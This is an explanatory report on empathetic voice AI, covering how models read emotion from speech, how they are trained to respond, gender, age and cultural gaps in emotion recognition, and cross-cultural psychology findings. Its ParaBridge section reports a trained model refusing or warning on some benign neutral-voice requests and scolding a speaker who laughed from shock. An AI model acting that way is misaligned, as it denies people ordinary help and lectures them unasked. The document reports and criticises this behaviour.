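# Ethical risks of empathetic voice AI: bias, cultural variation and the emotional effects of machine sympathy

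## What an empathetic voice system is and how it works

Empathetic voice AI is software that talks with people aloud and adapts its replies to how they sound as well as what they say. Pitch, pace, loudness, voice quality, sighs and sobs, which researchers call paralinguistic cues, carry information that a transcript leaves out. Listeners use these cues to guess a speaker's mood, and the same sounds also suggest an age, a gender and an accent. The terms perceived age and perceived gender refer to what a voice suggests, which may differ from the speaker's actual age and gender. An empathetic voice system uses some of this information to choose words that express understanding or concern, and usually a matching tone of voice.

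Hume's *Speech-to-Speech (EVI)*, the documentation for a product that other companies build into their own services, makes the most explicit claims about emotion. According to Hume, the system measures the tune, rhythm and timbre of a user's speech, answers frustration in an apologetic tone and answers sadness with sympathy. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the July announcement of the models behind ChatGPT's voice mode, focuses more on timing. GPT-Live listens while it speaks, says "mhmm" to show attention and stays quiet when a user needs a moment to think. According to OpenAI, more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through voice features, including dictation. The Taiwanese daily Liberty Times (自由時報) reported in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) that developers gained access to a successor, GPT-Live-1.1, on 19 November. Pal (2026), in *Gemini could finally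 let you choose how friendly it sounds*, reported that Google was testing controls that let users set the Gemini assistant's energy, warmth, formality and speaking speed.

An older man says "I got the results back today" in a flat voice. A young woman says the same words through tears, and so does a child, in an ordinary voice. The words don't reveal what the results were or whether they were good. Most people would answer the three speakers differently, and could be wrong about every one of them. The man may be devastated, or he may always talk like that. The woman may be crying with relief, and the child may be talking about a spelling test.

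### From sound to reply

The older way to build a voice assistant is a cascaded system, in which separate models run one after another. A speech-to-text model transcribes the recording, a language model writes a reply to the transcript, and a text-to-speech model reads the reply aloud. OpenAI built the original ChatGPT Voice this way, and acknowledges that information could get lost between models and that responses were slow and stilted.

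In the example, the transcriber produces the same six words three times. The language model gets no other information from the voice, so the man, the woman and the child receive the same answer, apart from random variation, unless earlier turns of the conversation differ. This keeps stereotypes about old men's voices out of the reply, but it also means the system talks to a sobbing woman as it would to a cheerful one.

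A speech language model takes in audio directly. Commercial makers publish little about how their models work. OpenAI has not disclosed several details about GPT-Live, including its architecture and training data, according to *One model talks, another one thinks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Open research models are easier to inspect. In *Sympatheia*, Dindar, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe one they built at Columbia University on an existing open model, GLM-4-Voice, and presented in June.

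Sympatheia's audio encoder cuts the sound into slices and replaces each slice with an entry, or token, from a fixed codebook, at 12.5 tokens per second. "I got the results back today" takes about two seconds to say and becomes some 25 tokens. A language-model backbone with nine billion parameters processes those tokens and generates new ones that encode a spoken reply, which a decoder turns into a sound wave. The system produces its answer without first transcribing the speech, but the woman's sob can affect the reply only if the encoder, which compresses speech heavily, preserves it and the backbone uses it.

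Designers can also extend an ordinary cascade with speech emotion recognition, which assigns an emotion label or score to a recording. Hume's product resembles this hybrid in that it returns a transcript with expression measures attached to each sentence, but a speech language model also guides its replies.

| Information in the recording | Cascaded system | Cascade with emotion scores | Speech language model |
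|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Survive, apart from transcription errors | Survive, apart from transcription errors | Survive inside the audio tokens |
| Pitch, pace, loudness | Mostly lost | Survive only as scores | Survive as far as the encoder preserves them |
| Sighs and sobs | Lost, unless the transcriber notes them | May raise or lower a score | Survive as far as the encoder preserves them |
| Perceived age, gender, accent | Lost, apart from hints in the wording | Lost, but can skew the scores | Can reach the backbone and influence the reply |

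A voice system also has to interpret silence. The voice models that OpenAI used just before GPT-Live treated a stretch of silence as the end of a turn, so they could interrupt a user who had only paused, for example to hold back tears. GPT-Live decides many times a second whether to speak, wait or interrupt, and Hume's system uses the speaker's tone to estimate when a turn has ended.

### What the word empathy covers

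Empathy refers to several things that often occur together in people. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person feels. Affective empathy is sharing the feeling. Sympathy, also called empathic concern, is concern for another person's suffering and does not require feeling the same thing. A nurse who hears the older man's sentence may work out that he is frightened, feel some of the fear herself and want to stay with him. These can also occur separately, as when a skilled con artist understands the man's fear very well but has no concern for him.

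Simulated empathy is the use of words and tone that express understanding or concern, whether or not the system feels anything. It can imitate each of the human varieties. Dindar and colleagues gave the model that wrote their training data a separate goal for each of twelve emotional states. For an excited user, the goal was to match the user's energy and celebrate, which in a person would be a sign of affective empathy. For a sad user, it was to comfort and validate, which in a person would be a sign of sympathy. The instructions also required the replies to make clear to a listener which emotion the assistant was responding to, so the replies displayed understanding too.

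Such displays do not settle whether the system feels anything. Its designers trained it to produce them, and successful training would do so whether or not the system had an inner life. A missing display is equally uninformative, because a cascaded assistant that ignores a sob never received it. Whether it is wrong to offer people simulated empathy is a separate ethical question, which a person can answer either way without first deciding what machines feel.

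### Training on caring replies

Developers commonly start with supervised training on recordings of people speaking, each paired with a reply that the developers consider caring. The model generates its reply token by token, and training raises the probability of each token in the example reply, given the recording. After training on enough pairs, the model is more likely to respond to a tearful recording with a comforting reply.

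Dindar and colleagues trained Sympatheia on about 18,000 synthetic pairs of user lines and assistant replies. A text model wrote both sides, and a speech generator voiced them, following instructions such as "very sad" or "very angry" for the user and "warm, gentle, reassuring" or "calm, firm, controlled" for the assistant. The team acknowledges that such material may not capture the diversity and disfluency of spontaneous speech. A man who hides bad news behind a flat voice sounds very different from a synthetic voice performing "very sad".

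Sympatheia's main addition is an explicit control signal made of two numbers, each between −1 and +1. Valence measures how pleasant or unpleasant the user's feeling is, and arousal measures how activated the user is. Sadness has a valence of −0.75 and an arousal of −0.65, anxiety has −0.40 and +0.65, and a neutral state has zero for both. The system inserts the two numbers into the model's instructions. They can come from a camera that reads facial expression, from body sensors, from a written description of the user's mood or from a setting the user picks.

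To teach the model to use the signal, the team wrote 500 emotionally neutral questions and gave each one twelve replies, one per emotional state. The question and the voice stay the same across the twelve, so only the two numbers can account for the differences between the replies. The team also withheld the numbers from a third of the examples with a non-neutral emotion, so that the model would learn to work from the speech alone when there is no signal.

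When a sensor's reading is uncertain, Sympatheia averages the coordinates of the possible emotions, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a camera system rates the older man as 80 percent likely to be neutral and 20 percent likely to be sad. The average places him at valence −0.15 and arousal −0.13. The nearest of the twelve anchor points is neutral, and the training goal for neutral users is to answer helpfully without commenting on their emotional state. If he has had bad news, the less likely reading, sadness, was the one that mattered. Dindar and colleagues call their coordinates heuristic and state that no universal mapping from emotion words to such numbers exists across cultures or individuals.

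### Rewarding replies that fit the voice

A model that learns by imitating good examples can pick up warm phrases without connecting them to the speaker. Many developers therefore add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several replies to the same recording and training favors the ones that score best. *EchoChat* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what such a score can contain. Its model first writes out what it detects in the voice, then what the user may be thinking and needing, then a plan for support, and finally the reply.

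A judge model, an AI model that scores another model's output, grades each written step. If the description of the voice scores below a threshold, the inference about the user's state and the plan for support get no credit, however sensible they look. The rule exists because early errors affect every later step. A model that mistakes the older man's flat voice for calm will give a breezy answer even if it reasons well from there. EchoChat's inference step is also the closest these systems come to cognitive empathy, at least as a procedure.

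A separate reward model grades the spoken reply. It gives zero to five points for supportive and coherent content, and a yes or no for whether the emotion in the voice suits the user's state. To train this grader, the team paired good replies with versions in which the speech carried an unsuitable emotion, so that kind words in a jolly voice would lose points. The reasoning steps count for half of the total reward, the reply for 40 percent and correct formatting for the remaining 10 percent. The system therefore learns to give replies that other models score highly, using rules based on their writers' idea of a fitting reply, which may or may not be what the tearful woman would want.

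### When a model registers a cue and ignores it

A speech language model can detect a vocal cue and still answer as if it had received only text. *ParaBridge* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) documented this in June with Qwen3-Omni-thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model answered 52.8 percent of multiple-choice questions about paralinguistic cues correctly. But when a child's voice asked for something unsafe for a child, it adjusted its answer to the voice in only 6.1 percent of cases. Its average across six tests of this general kind was 14.6 percent. A short written reminder to attend to the speaker's voice or the background sounds raised that average to 29.0 percent, so the model already had much of the ability but was not using it.

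ParaBridge trains the effect of the reminder into the model. The model first answers a recording without the reminder. It then processes that answer again with the reminder in its instructions, and calculates at every token how likely each possible next token now is. Training moves the probabilities the model produces without the reminder toward those it produces with it. After training on 1,000 recordings, all of a child speaking or of an adult with a child audible nearby, the average rose to 40.3 percent without the reminder. The model's internal representations barely changed except in the last two of its 48 layers, just before it produces output, which suggests that training changed how the model uses the cues but had little effect on how it perceives them.

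In one control experiment, the team replaced the audio in the reminded pass with a transcript and a short description such as "the speaker is a young child". The average then reached only 29.2 percent. The experiment tested training signals rather than finished products, but it gives some reason, when choosing an architecture, to doubt that a transcript with labels can replace the recording.

Wang and colleagues warn that ParaBridge, though more sensitive to vocal cues, can over-react to them and produce "unsolicited emotional commentary on benign audio". To measure false alarms, they kept the words of risky recordings and removed the cue that made them risky, for example by having an adult voice or an emotionally neutral voice speak the line. The trained model still refused, or gave a warning about the voice, on 7.3 percent of the neutral-voice recordings, compared with 10.4 percent for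 the original model with its reminder and 15.0 percent for a version trained on selected good replies. If that rate carried over to real use, a person with an ordinary flat voice would get an unwanted remark or refusal about once in fourteen such requests.

Some of the published successes are also uncomfortable. In one, a speaker laughs while reporting an earthquake that killed more than 200 people, and ParaBridge tells them the laughter is inappropriate and harmful. The team presents this as a correct response to a mismatch between words and voice. But people also laugh from shock or nerves, and a system meant to be considerate would scold them for it.

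### Where the three speakers can part ways

The system first has to recognize the speaker's emotion. It might register the older man's voice as neutral, tired or sad, and every later step depends on that result. Dindar and colleagues tested how much recognition errors matter by adding random noise to Sympatheia's two control numbers. At the highest noise level, a judge model's rating of how well the replies suited the intended emotion fell from 4.32 to 3.30 out of 5. Random noise affects all speakers about equally, but errors concentrated among old men, or speakers with one accent, could leave the average nearly unchanged while that group consistently got poor replies.

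The model then chooses its words, and it can go wrong here even after it has recognized the cue. In the ParaBridge examples, a speaker says "Hey, Mom, can we talk for a minute?" once sadly and once happily. The original model failed to tell the deliveries apart, while the trained ParaBridge model offered support to the sad speaker and a light welcome to the happy one. Perceived age can also change the response. When a child's voice asked how to practice archery alone at home, the original model gave step-by-step instructions, while the ParaBridge model addressed the speaker as "kid" and suggested a club with coaches. That response is sensible for a child, but an adult with a high, light voice would find it insulting.

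Tone is a further choice, because the same words can sound kind or brisk. In Sympatheia, the arousal value of the target emotion correlated with the average pitch of the reply at 0.40, compared with 0.12 in the model it was built on, so the control signal affects the sound of the answer as well as its content. In the training data, replies to tired users have a slow, low-energy, gentle voice. If the system classified the older man as tired, he might find this voice kind or condescending. The company that deploys a system can also influence its tone. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* offers developers more control over how their voice agents speak and act.

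Even the same reply can affect people differently. "I'm so sorry, that must be hard" may comfort the young woman if the news was bad, but it will baffle her if she is crying with relief. The man may find it intrusive, and the child may take it as proof that the voice is a friend. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the July models, lists child-coded voices and emotional reliance among the subjects its testers examined. The company has said it will keep measuring emotional reliance now that the models are in use.

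## Errors in recognizing emotion across gender and age

A voice system can respond well to an older man's flat voice only if it recognizes what he feels, and these systems recognize some people's emotions better than others'. Most research on these differences compares men with women, using recordings of actors or podcast speakers. There is little evidence on older people and children.

### What the systems learn from

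In most current speech emotion recognition systems, an encoder such as wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT or WavLM first learns general patterns of sound from large amounts of unlabeled speech. Developers then use recordings labeled by human raters to train a much smaller classifier, which turns the encoder's output into an emotion label.

Those labels record the emotion listeners heard, which may differ from what the speaker felt. The largest collection, MSP-Podcast, consists of short clips from English-language podcasts. Version 2.0 has 267,905 clips from 3,641 speakers, according to *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* (2026), and at least five people rated each clip. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) explains that a majority vote decides the category, such as anger or sadness, and that valence and arousal scores are averages of the raters' answers on a seven-point scale.

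Raters often disagree about which emotion a clip expresses. *Learning from Annotation Uncertainty* measures disagreement on a scale from 0, where everyone picks the same emotion, to 1, where the votes spread evenly over all categories. A fifth of the training clips and a third of the clips in one test set scored above 0.6. Clips with no clear majority get the label "mixed", and some studies, such as *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (2026), leave them out.

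If five raters listen to the older man and three choose neutral while two choose sad, his label becomes neutral. A model that predicts "neutral" then counts as correct, even if he was grieving.

Researchers who use acted recordings at least know which emotion the speaker was trying to express. In CREMA-D, a widely used set, 91 actors speak 12 sentences in six emotions. But acted speech, like the synthetic speech in Sympatheia's training data, can differ from the way people sound in ordinary life. Some acted sets also rely on very few raters. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) reports that only six people labeled the about 10,000 clips in IEMOCAP. One rater's habits can therefore affect a large part of the set.

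### Measuring a gap

A system's true-positive rate (TPR) for an emotion is the share of people with that emotion in whom the system detects it. If a system detects sadness in the voices of 80 out of 100 sad women and 65 out of 100 sad men, its TPR is 80 percent for women and 65 percent for men, a gap of 15 percentage points. If it offers comfort only when it detects sadness, 35 of the men and 20 of the women receive none.

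The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the emotion whom the system labels with it anyway. If the same system detects sadness in 12 of 100 women who are not sad and in 5 of 100 such men, the gap is 7 points, and 12 women receive sympathy for no reason. For each emotion:

TPR = detected cases ÷ all people who have the emotion

FPR = false alarms ÷ all people who do not have the emotion

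TPR gap = |TPR for women − TPR for men|

FPR gap = |FPR for women − FPR for men|

Both the rate of missed emotions and the rate of false detections matter. A system that labeled every man sad would miss none of the sad men, but it would also mislabel the cheerful men and try to console them.

When both gaps are zero, the system satisfies a standard called equalized odds. A different standard, demographic parity, requires the system to label women and men sad equally often, whatever they feel. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, explains that no informative system can meet both standards when the groups differ in how often they have the emotion. If 40 of every 100 women who call a helpline are sad and 20 of every 100 men are, a perfect recognizer has no error gap but labels women sad twice as often as men. Equalized odds is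 the more sensible standard for deciding whom to comfort, because parity would mean consoling some men who aren't sad or ignoring some sad women.

Equalized odds, however, assumes that the labels are correct. If raters miss men's sadness more often than women's, a model that reproduces their labels perfectly will show no gap in error rates. The survey therefore includes a condition on the labels themselves: people with the same feeling should have the same chance of receiving a given label, whatever their group.

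### How unequal errors arise

The evidence is mixed on whether raters violate this condition. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) examined RAVDESS, another set of acted recordings, and found that raters scored women's recordings as more intense than men's, after controlling for the emotion, the sentence and the intended intensity. The models in the study erred in the same direction. A similar difference appears in writing. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) analyzed data in which annotators guessed the emotion behind short descriptions of events. The annotators were wrong 27.8 percent of the time for male authors and 23.6 percent for female authors. But *Detecting gender differences in perception of emotion in crowdsourced data* (2019) found no statistically significant difference in how raters scored male and female speakers.

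The CREMA-D dataset shows why the cause is hard to establish. Its actors all performed the same six emotions. *EMO-Debias* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2025) kept only the clips on which more than half of the raters agreed. In one test portion, raters agreed on sadness in 35 clips of women and only 7 of men, although the counts for neutral were similar (263 and 250). The women may have acted sadness more audibly, or the raters may have heard sadness more readily in women's voices. In either case, a model trained on labels like these gets few examples of sad men.

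To test the effect of such imbalances, the team trained classifiers on increasingly lopsided data. Men supplied most of the examples of anger and neutral speech, for instance, and women most of the examples of sadness. As the ratio between the genders went from 1:1 to 1:40, the typical TPR gap grew from 8 to 21 points on MSP-Podcast and from 10 to 31 on CREMA-D. A developer who looked only at the overall F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, would have missed the growing gap on MSP-Podcast, because that score only changed from 0.41 to 0.42.

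Some errors would remain even with balanced data, because the same features of a voice vary with both emotion and identity. Pitch rises with fear and excitement, but it also differs by sex and age. A classifier that treats high pitch as a sign of fear will tend to label high-voiced speakers as afraid more often, whatever they feel. Removing pitch from the recording would also remove much of the evidence of fear.

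### Which gender fares worse

Gender gaps in emotion recognition vary by emotion and dataset. In *Emo-bias*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained 96 models on six datasets and found that overall recognition was slightly better for women, but the gaps for individual emotions were much larger. On Taiwanese podcasts, the F1 score (out of 100) was about 25 points higher for men on neutral speech and about 29 points lower on happiness. On English podcasts, both gaps shrank to a few points, and women's largest advantage was in anger. The gaps tended to follow the mix of emotions in men's and women's training clips, strongly in the acted datasets and moderately in the podcasts.

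Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, tried to separate the effect of gender from other influences. They trained HuBERT and WavLM on CREMA-D and measured each model's error on each test recording. They then trained a small model to predict those errors from the actor's sex, age, race and ethnicity, along with 100 features of the speech. The small model's weight for sex estimates how much sex contributes to the error.

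Error was higher for women in anger, disgust, sadness and neutral speech, and higher for men in happiness and fear. The largest weight in both HuBERT and WavLM was for men's happiness. Race and ethnicity had weaker effects. The team split the recordings at random within each emotion, so the same actors probably appear in both the training and test data. The pattern could differ for voices absent from the training data.

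### Gender gaps in speech language models

These studies tested classifiers built to recognize emotion. In *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (March 2026), Pang, Gao and colleagues studied speech language models instead. They used MELD-ST, which contains lines from the American sitcom *Friends* and its Japanese and German dubs, labeled with seven emotions. They assigned each speaker a gender by checking video, audio and cast lists, which gave 14,244 female and 15,008 male lines. Of these, 3,000 formed the test set.

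The five models, all from 2024 or 2025, were Qwen2-Audio, Voxtral-Mini, GPT-4o mini audio, Kimi-Audio and Ultravox. Each model had to name the emotion in a recording, once from the speech alone and once with a correct transcript added. Pang and colleagues calculated the gender gap by averaging the differences between women and men in true positive rate, false positive rate, accuracy and weighted F1, which counts common emotions more heavily.

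With speech alone as input, the average gender gap across the three languages ranged from 1.9 points for Ultravox to 5.6 for Voxtral-Mini. Although Ultravox had the smallest gap, it recognized emotion poorly for both genders, with a weighted F1 of only 27.4 out of 100, the lowest of the five models. The gap also varied by language. For GPT-4o mini audio, it was 6.0 points in English, 3.7 in German and 2.6 in Japanese.

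Adding a transcript, which is the same whoever speaks the words, raised the weighted F1 of four of the five models but did not consistently narrow the gap. Voxtral-Mini's gap narrowed from 5.6 to 3.3 points, while Ultravox's widened from 1.9 to 4.9. For GPT-4o mini audio, the transcript narrowed the gap by 1.8 points in English and widened it by more than 2 in German.

Small differences in these results may be due to chance. Each language has only about 500 test lines per gender, so at an accuracy near 50 percent, chance alone would produce an average accuracy gap of about 2.5 points between genders, even for a perfectly fair model. The broad finding that better recognition does not reliably mean more equal recognition is safer than any ranking of the five models.

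### Training for smaller gaps

Pang and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap while training Qwen2-Audio to recognize emotion. Ordinary training lowers the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answers are, averaged over all recordings. Their method adds a penalty based on the difference between the average loss for women and for men within each language. Only the language with the largest difference counts:

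Total loss = average loss + weight × (largest within-language gender difference)²

If the difference in how the model treats men and women is 0.1 in English, 0.1 in German and 0.4 in Japanese, the average of 0.2 understates the Japanese difference by half. The penalty uses 0.4, so the model can reduce the penalty only by treating Japanese-speaking men and women more equally.

The weight determines how much this matters compared with getting the emotions right. A fixed weight of 10 halved the gap but also ruined recognition, as these results for speech alone show:

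| Training of Qwen2-Audio | Weighted F1 | Average gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No emotion training | 34.9 | 5.51 |
| Ordinary training, no penalty | 47.5 | 4.97 |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 32.7 | 3.74 |
| Fixed weight of 5 | 31.0 | 2.76 |
| Fixed weight of 10 | 29.7 | 2.47 |
| Adaptive weight | 51.4 | 4.34 |

With each of the fixed weights, the model recognized emotion less well than it had before any emotion training. A model can satisfy a penalty on differences by doing equally badly for everyone. In the invented example, such a model might detect sadness in 50 of the 100 women and 50 of the 100 men, which would close the gap but leave 45 more people without comfort than before.

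The adaptive weight starts at zero, so the model learns the task first. After each check on separate data, the weight rises if the gender difference exceeds a small tolerance and falls otherwise. This method gave the best recognition but narrowed the gender gap by only 0.6 points compared with ordinary training, a change well within chance. With a transcript, the gap was 3.53 points, slightly wider than the 3.42 points under ordinary training. In German, from speech alone, the accuracy gap was still 9.2 points.

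Simpler methods can reduce bias more when it comes from imbalanced data. In *EMO-Debias*, Lin and colleagues compared 13 methods on data with a 1:20 gender ratio. Reweighting, which gives more weight to examples from the rarer gender, cut the TPR gap on MSP-Podcast from 19 to 8 points, though F1 fell from 0.43 to 0.37. On CREMA-D it cut the gap from 28 to 17 points without lowering F1. Reweighting requires developers to know the gender of the speakers in their training data. The best method that didn't need this information still left a gap of 18 points on MSP-Podcast.

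Adversarial training tries to make a speaker's gender undetectable in the model's internal representation. On MSP-Podcast, it raised the true positive rate (TPR) gap from 19 to 52 points, even though it lowered the demographic parity gap from 12 to 3. A developer who measured only parity would have concluded that the training worked. The team believes that removing traces of gender disrupted the relationships among emotions, which often occur together.

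### Whether fairness survives a change of dataset

A system that treats men and women equally on its training data may not do so on other data. In *Is It Still Fair?*, Upadhyay, Chien and Lee (2025) took models trained on MSP-Podcast and tested them on BIIC-Podcast, a Taiwanese Mandarin collection labeled using the same procedure. Some loss of accuracy was likely because cultures differ in how they voice emotion, but the team wanted to examine the effect on fairness.

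Reweighting reduced the equalized-odds gap for anger on the English podcasts from 0.38 to 0.17, on a scale where 0 is fair. On the Mandarin podcasts, the gap fell only from 0.46 to 0.42. Some of the benefit carried over, since the Mandarin parity gap fell from 0.53 to 0.32, but this was still twice the English figure.

The team then trained the model on both collections together. Training penalized the model when a second network could predict a speaker's gender from its representations, and encouraged it to represent women's voices similarly in the two languages, and men's likewise. In a separate set of runs, the Mandarin equalized-odds gap for anger was 0.29 with this method, compared with 0.42 with reweighting. Overall recognition of anger was about one percentage point lower than in the same model without fairness training. Adversarial training worked better here than in *EMO-Debias*,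 perhaps because each model detected only one emotion. To repeat the procedure, a company expanding into a new language would need new recordings labeled with the speakers' gender.

### When voice and content overlap inside the model

Shamsaie and Modarressi (September 2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, looked for a cause in the encoders. They ran tests on 28,800 synthetic recordings, in which each of 24 voices speaks the same 120 sentences in each of ten styles, such as sad, cheerful and whispered. Differences between groups therefore cannot come from what people chose to say.

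An encoder turns each recording into a long list of numbers. Some combinations of those numbers change with the sentence, and some change with the voice. If the combinations overlap, a classifier that relies on the sentence will also react to the speaker. Shamsaie and Modarressi call the overlap leakage and measure it from 0 to 1. They proved, for simple linear classifiers and under an idealized model of the encoder, that the average squared difference between two groups is at least

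ρ² × δ² × leakage ÷ m

where ρ² is the share of the classifier's weight on sentence information, δ is the distance between the groups' average voices, and m is the number of dimensions compared. With no leakage, this minimum is zero. Across ten open encoders, leakage correlated at 0.93 with the measured differences.

That correlation concerns voices and words, and it is weak evidence about emotion. In the same data, the gender gap in recognizing speaking style did not grow with leakage. Parakeet had the most leakage (0.56) and a style gap of 0.035, while emotion2vec, an encoder designed for emotion, had the widest gap (0.052) with leakage of only 0.31. *Emo-bias* also found that associations between gender and pleasant or unpleasant emotion inside an encoder barely affected the final gaps, although it measured them differently.

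The pair also tested a fix, which gives more direct evidence on emotion. They added a small trainable component to WavLM that separates sentence, voice and style, and trained it on equal numbers of recordings from each voice. On real CREMA-D recordings, the gender gap in recognizing emotion fell from 4.4 to 1.8 points. The separation and the balanced training may both have contributed.

They also tested two commercial voice models. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 recognized speaking style correctly for 71.4 percent of female voices and 65.2 percent of male voices. Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live did so for 73.0 percent of female voices and 67.9 percent of male voices. All the voices came from one Google speech generator, which may produce more distinct styles in its female voices.

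### Older speakers and children

Older people rarely appear in the data. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (Borre, Wold and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only five of 92 datasets included anyone aged 65 or over. The study compared 12 Danish teenagers with 12 Danish adults aged 55 to 82. Each participant said "It is time to get ready" in a happy, sad, angry and calm voice, in Danish and in English. A model trained on English podcasts estimated the valence and arousal of each recording, and the researchers measured how far the estimates fell from the target emotion.

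The model's error did not differ significantly between the age groups. The largest difference was for sadness in Danish, where the average error was 0.37 for the adults and 0.29 for the teenagers. But with 12 people in each group, a study can reliably detect only very large differences, of more than one standard deviation. The participants were also trying to make their emotions obvious, unlike the older man with his test results.

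Other evidence on age is indirect. In CREMA-D, Ogunnubi and colleagues found slightly more error on most emotions for actors aged 20 to 35 than for other actors. Shamsaie and Modarressi found that two commercial models answered spoken questions less accurately for some age groups, with gaps of 3.2 and 2.5 points, but their test measured comprehension rather than emotion recognition.

Most of the evidence on children concerns transcription. *ChildVox* (2026), a benchmark for children's speech, cites several studies in which systems trained on adults transcribed children much less accurately. Children have shorter vocal tracts, which change the pitch and resonance of their voices, so emotion recognition could suffer too.

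*Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (2026) found that several emotion models trained on adult faces did poorly on children's. The models' internal representations already captured children's expressions, and the errors arose mainly in the final classifier. Adjusting that classifier with examples from a few dozen children removed most of the gap. If voice models fail in the same way, a similar adjustment might keep them from mistaking a calm child's high voice for a frightened one.

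## Cultural differences in how emotion is voiced and heard

Suppose the older man speaks Taiwanese Mandarin, but the system's training data came from English podcasts that people labeled by ear. Whether the system can interpret his voice depends partly on how much of vocal emotion all humans share, which psychologists have disputed for decades. Strong universalists believe that people everywhere innately express and recognize the same emotions through sounds such as screams, sobs and laughs. In dialect theory, a milder version of this view, the signals are shared but vary somewhat between cultures. Constructionists believe that a voice mainly conveys valence and arousal, which listeners interpret as anger, fear or grief using concepts learned from their own culture.

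### Two experiments with Himba listeners

People can often recognize emotions in languages they don't understand. In *Processing emotional prosody in a foreign language*, German and Hebrew speakers identified anger, fear, happiness and sadness in each other's languages from prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech. But these groups see many of the same films and television shows, so they could have learned the vocal signals that way. A stricter test would use listeners with little exposure to the speakers' culture.

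Two research teams worked with the Himba, herders in remote villages of northern Namibia. In *Universal vocal signals of emotion*, Sauter, Eisner and colleagues (2009) tested 29 Himba and 25 British listeners. Each listener heard a short story about a person in an emotional situation, then two wordless sounds made by English speakers, and chose the one the person would make. The Himba listeners did better than chance for six of nine emotions. Sauter and colleagues concluded that all humans share vocal signals for a few basic emotions, while the signals for most positive emotions are specific to a culture.

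The team published a fuller version in 2010, in which each group also heard the other's voices. The textbook chapter *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory* reports that the British listeners matched all nine emotions in Himba voices. The Himba listeners failed to match relief even in Himba voices, so some of their errors may have come from the stories or the task rather than from unfamiliar sounds.

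In *Cultural Relativity in Perceiving Emotion From Vocalizations* (2014), Gendron, Roberson and colleagues used similar sounds without stories and asked 24 Himba and 24 American listeners to name the emotion in their own words. The table compares the results. The matching scores follow from the test statistics that Sauter and colleagues published, and guessing on that task would give 50 percent.

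| Emotion | British, matching (2009) | Himba, matching (2009) | Himba, own words (2014) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 97% | 83% | 79% |
| Disgust | 99% | 74% | Under 5% |
| Surprise | 92% | 73% | Under 5% |
| Fear | 99% | 70% | No better than chance |
| Sadness | 95% | 65% | Under 5% |
| Anger | 95% | 64% | Under 5% |
| Achievement or triumph | 99% | No better than chance | Under 5% |
| Relief | 91% | No better than chance | Under 5% |
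| Sensual pleasure | 86% | No better than chance | Under 5% |

The Himba listeners named an action, such as screaming, rather than a feeling on 69 percent of trials, compared with 12 percent for the Americans. When asked for a feeling, the Himba listeners usually gave one, but seldom the expected one. Still, their answers had the right valence about half the time and the right arousal 37 percent of the time. Gendron and colleagues concluded that listeners can recognize valence across cultures, but often not specific emotions.

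### How the task affects the result

Forced-choice tests can overstate how much people agree. In the experiment by Sauter and colleagues, the wrong sound had the same valence as the right one in half the trials and the opposite valence in the other half. A listener who could tell only pleasant from unpleasant would get all the opposite-valence trials right and guess on the rest, scoring 75 percent overall. Five of the six successful Himba scores are below 75 percent.

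Gendron and colleagues tested this explanation with another 37 Himba listeners. They reused the stories and varied the sound offered as the wrong answer. After a story about anger, for example, a listener might choose between a growl and a scream of fear, which are both unpleasant and energetic, or between a growl and a triumphant "woohoo", which differ in valence. The listeners beat chance only when the two sounds differed in valence but had similar arousal, and then scored only 61 percent.

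The experiment only weakly supports the constructionist view. When the sounds differed in both valence and arousal, which should have been the easiest case, the listeners did no better than chance. Each listener also gave only four or five answers per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest ability to recognize specific emotions.

Sauter's team later reanalyzed its data and found that valence could not explain the results. The team also defended having listeners explain the emotion in each story before hearing the sounds. Gendron's team replied in 2015 that this check may have taught the listeners Western categories just before the test. But without such a check, a wrong answer may only mean that the listener misunderstood the story.

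Asking people to use their own words can bias results in the opposite direction. A listener who answers "screaming" may still know that the person is afraid. *Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition*, a study of listeners in Portugal and Guinea-Bissau, also warns that differences in education and language may have affected the 2014 results.

Another option is to keep the fixed list of answers but make valence useless as a clue. In *Cross-cultural decoding of positive and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations* (Laukka, Elfenbein and colleagues, 2013), Swedish listeners judged wordless sounds made by actors from India, Kenya, Singapore and the United States. In one experiment, all nine possible answers were positive emotions. The listeners chose the intended emotion 39 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing, so they must have heard more than valence.

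A 2019 experiment on speech prosody supports a similar conclusion. American and Indian participants judged 2,519 samples recorded by 100 actors from five cultures. Prosody conveyed at least 12 kinds of emotion in both countries, and emotion categories explained the judgments better than valence and similar features did. Speech like this is closer to a voice assistant's input than screams and growls are, but the speakers were acting and the listeners weren't isolated from each other's cultures.

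Hume AI, which sells emotion-sensitive voice software, collected data on vocal bursts (sounds such as sighs and gasps) in China, India, South Africa, the United States and Venezuela. Participants imitated recordings and judged what they meant. A neural network identified 24 kinds of expression in the imitations. Brooks reports in *Hume AI Publication in Nature Human Behavior* that 79 percent of the emotions and mental states kept their meaning across the countries. But people who copy a recording may make a sound they would never make on their own, so the method can hide differences in how cultures express emotion.

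### The own-group advantage

*Cross-Cultural Emotion Recognition and In-Group Advantage in Vocal Expression* (2020) combined 37 studies of voices from 26 cultural groups and listeners from 44. People recognized many emotions across cultures at better than chance, but they did better with voices from their own culture. Researchers call this the own-group or in-group advantage. Dialect theory attributes it to small differences in how people express emotion, which build up within each group much as accents do.

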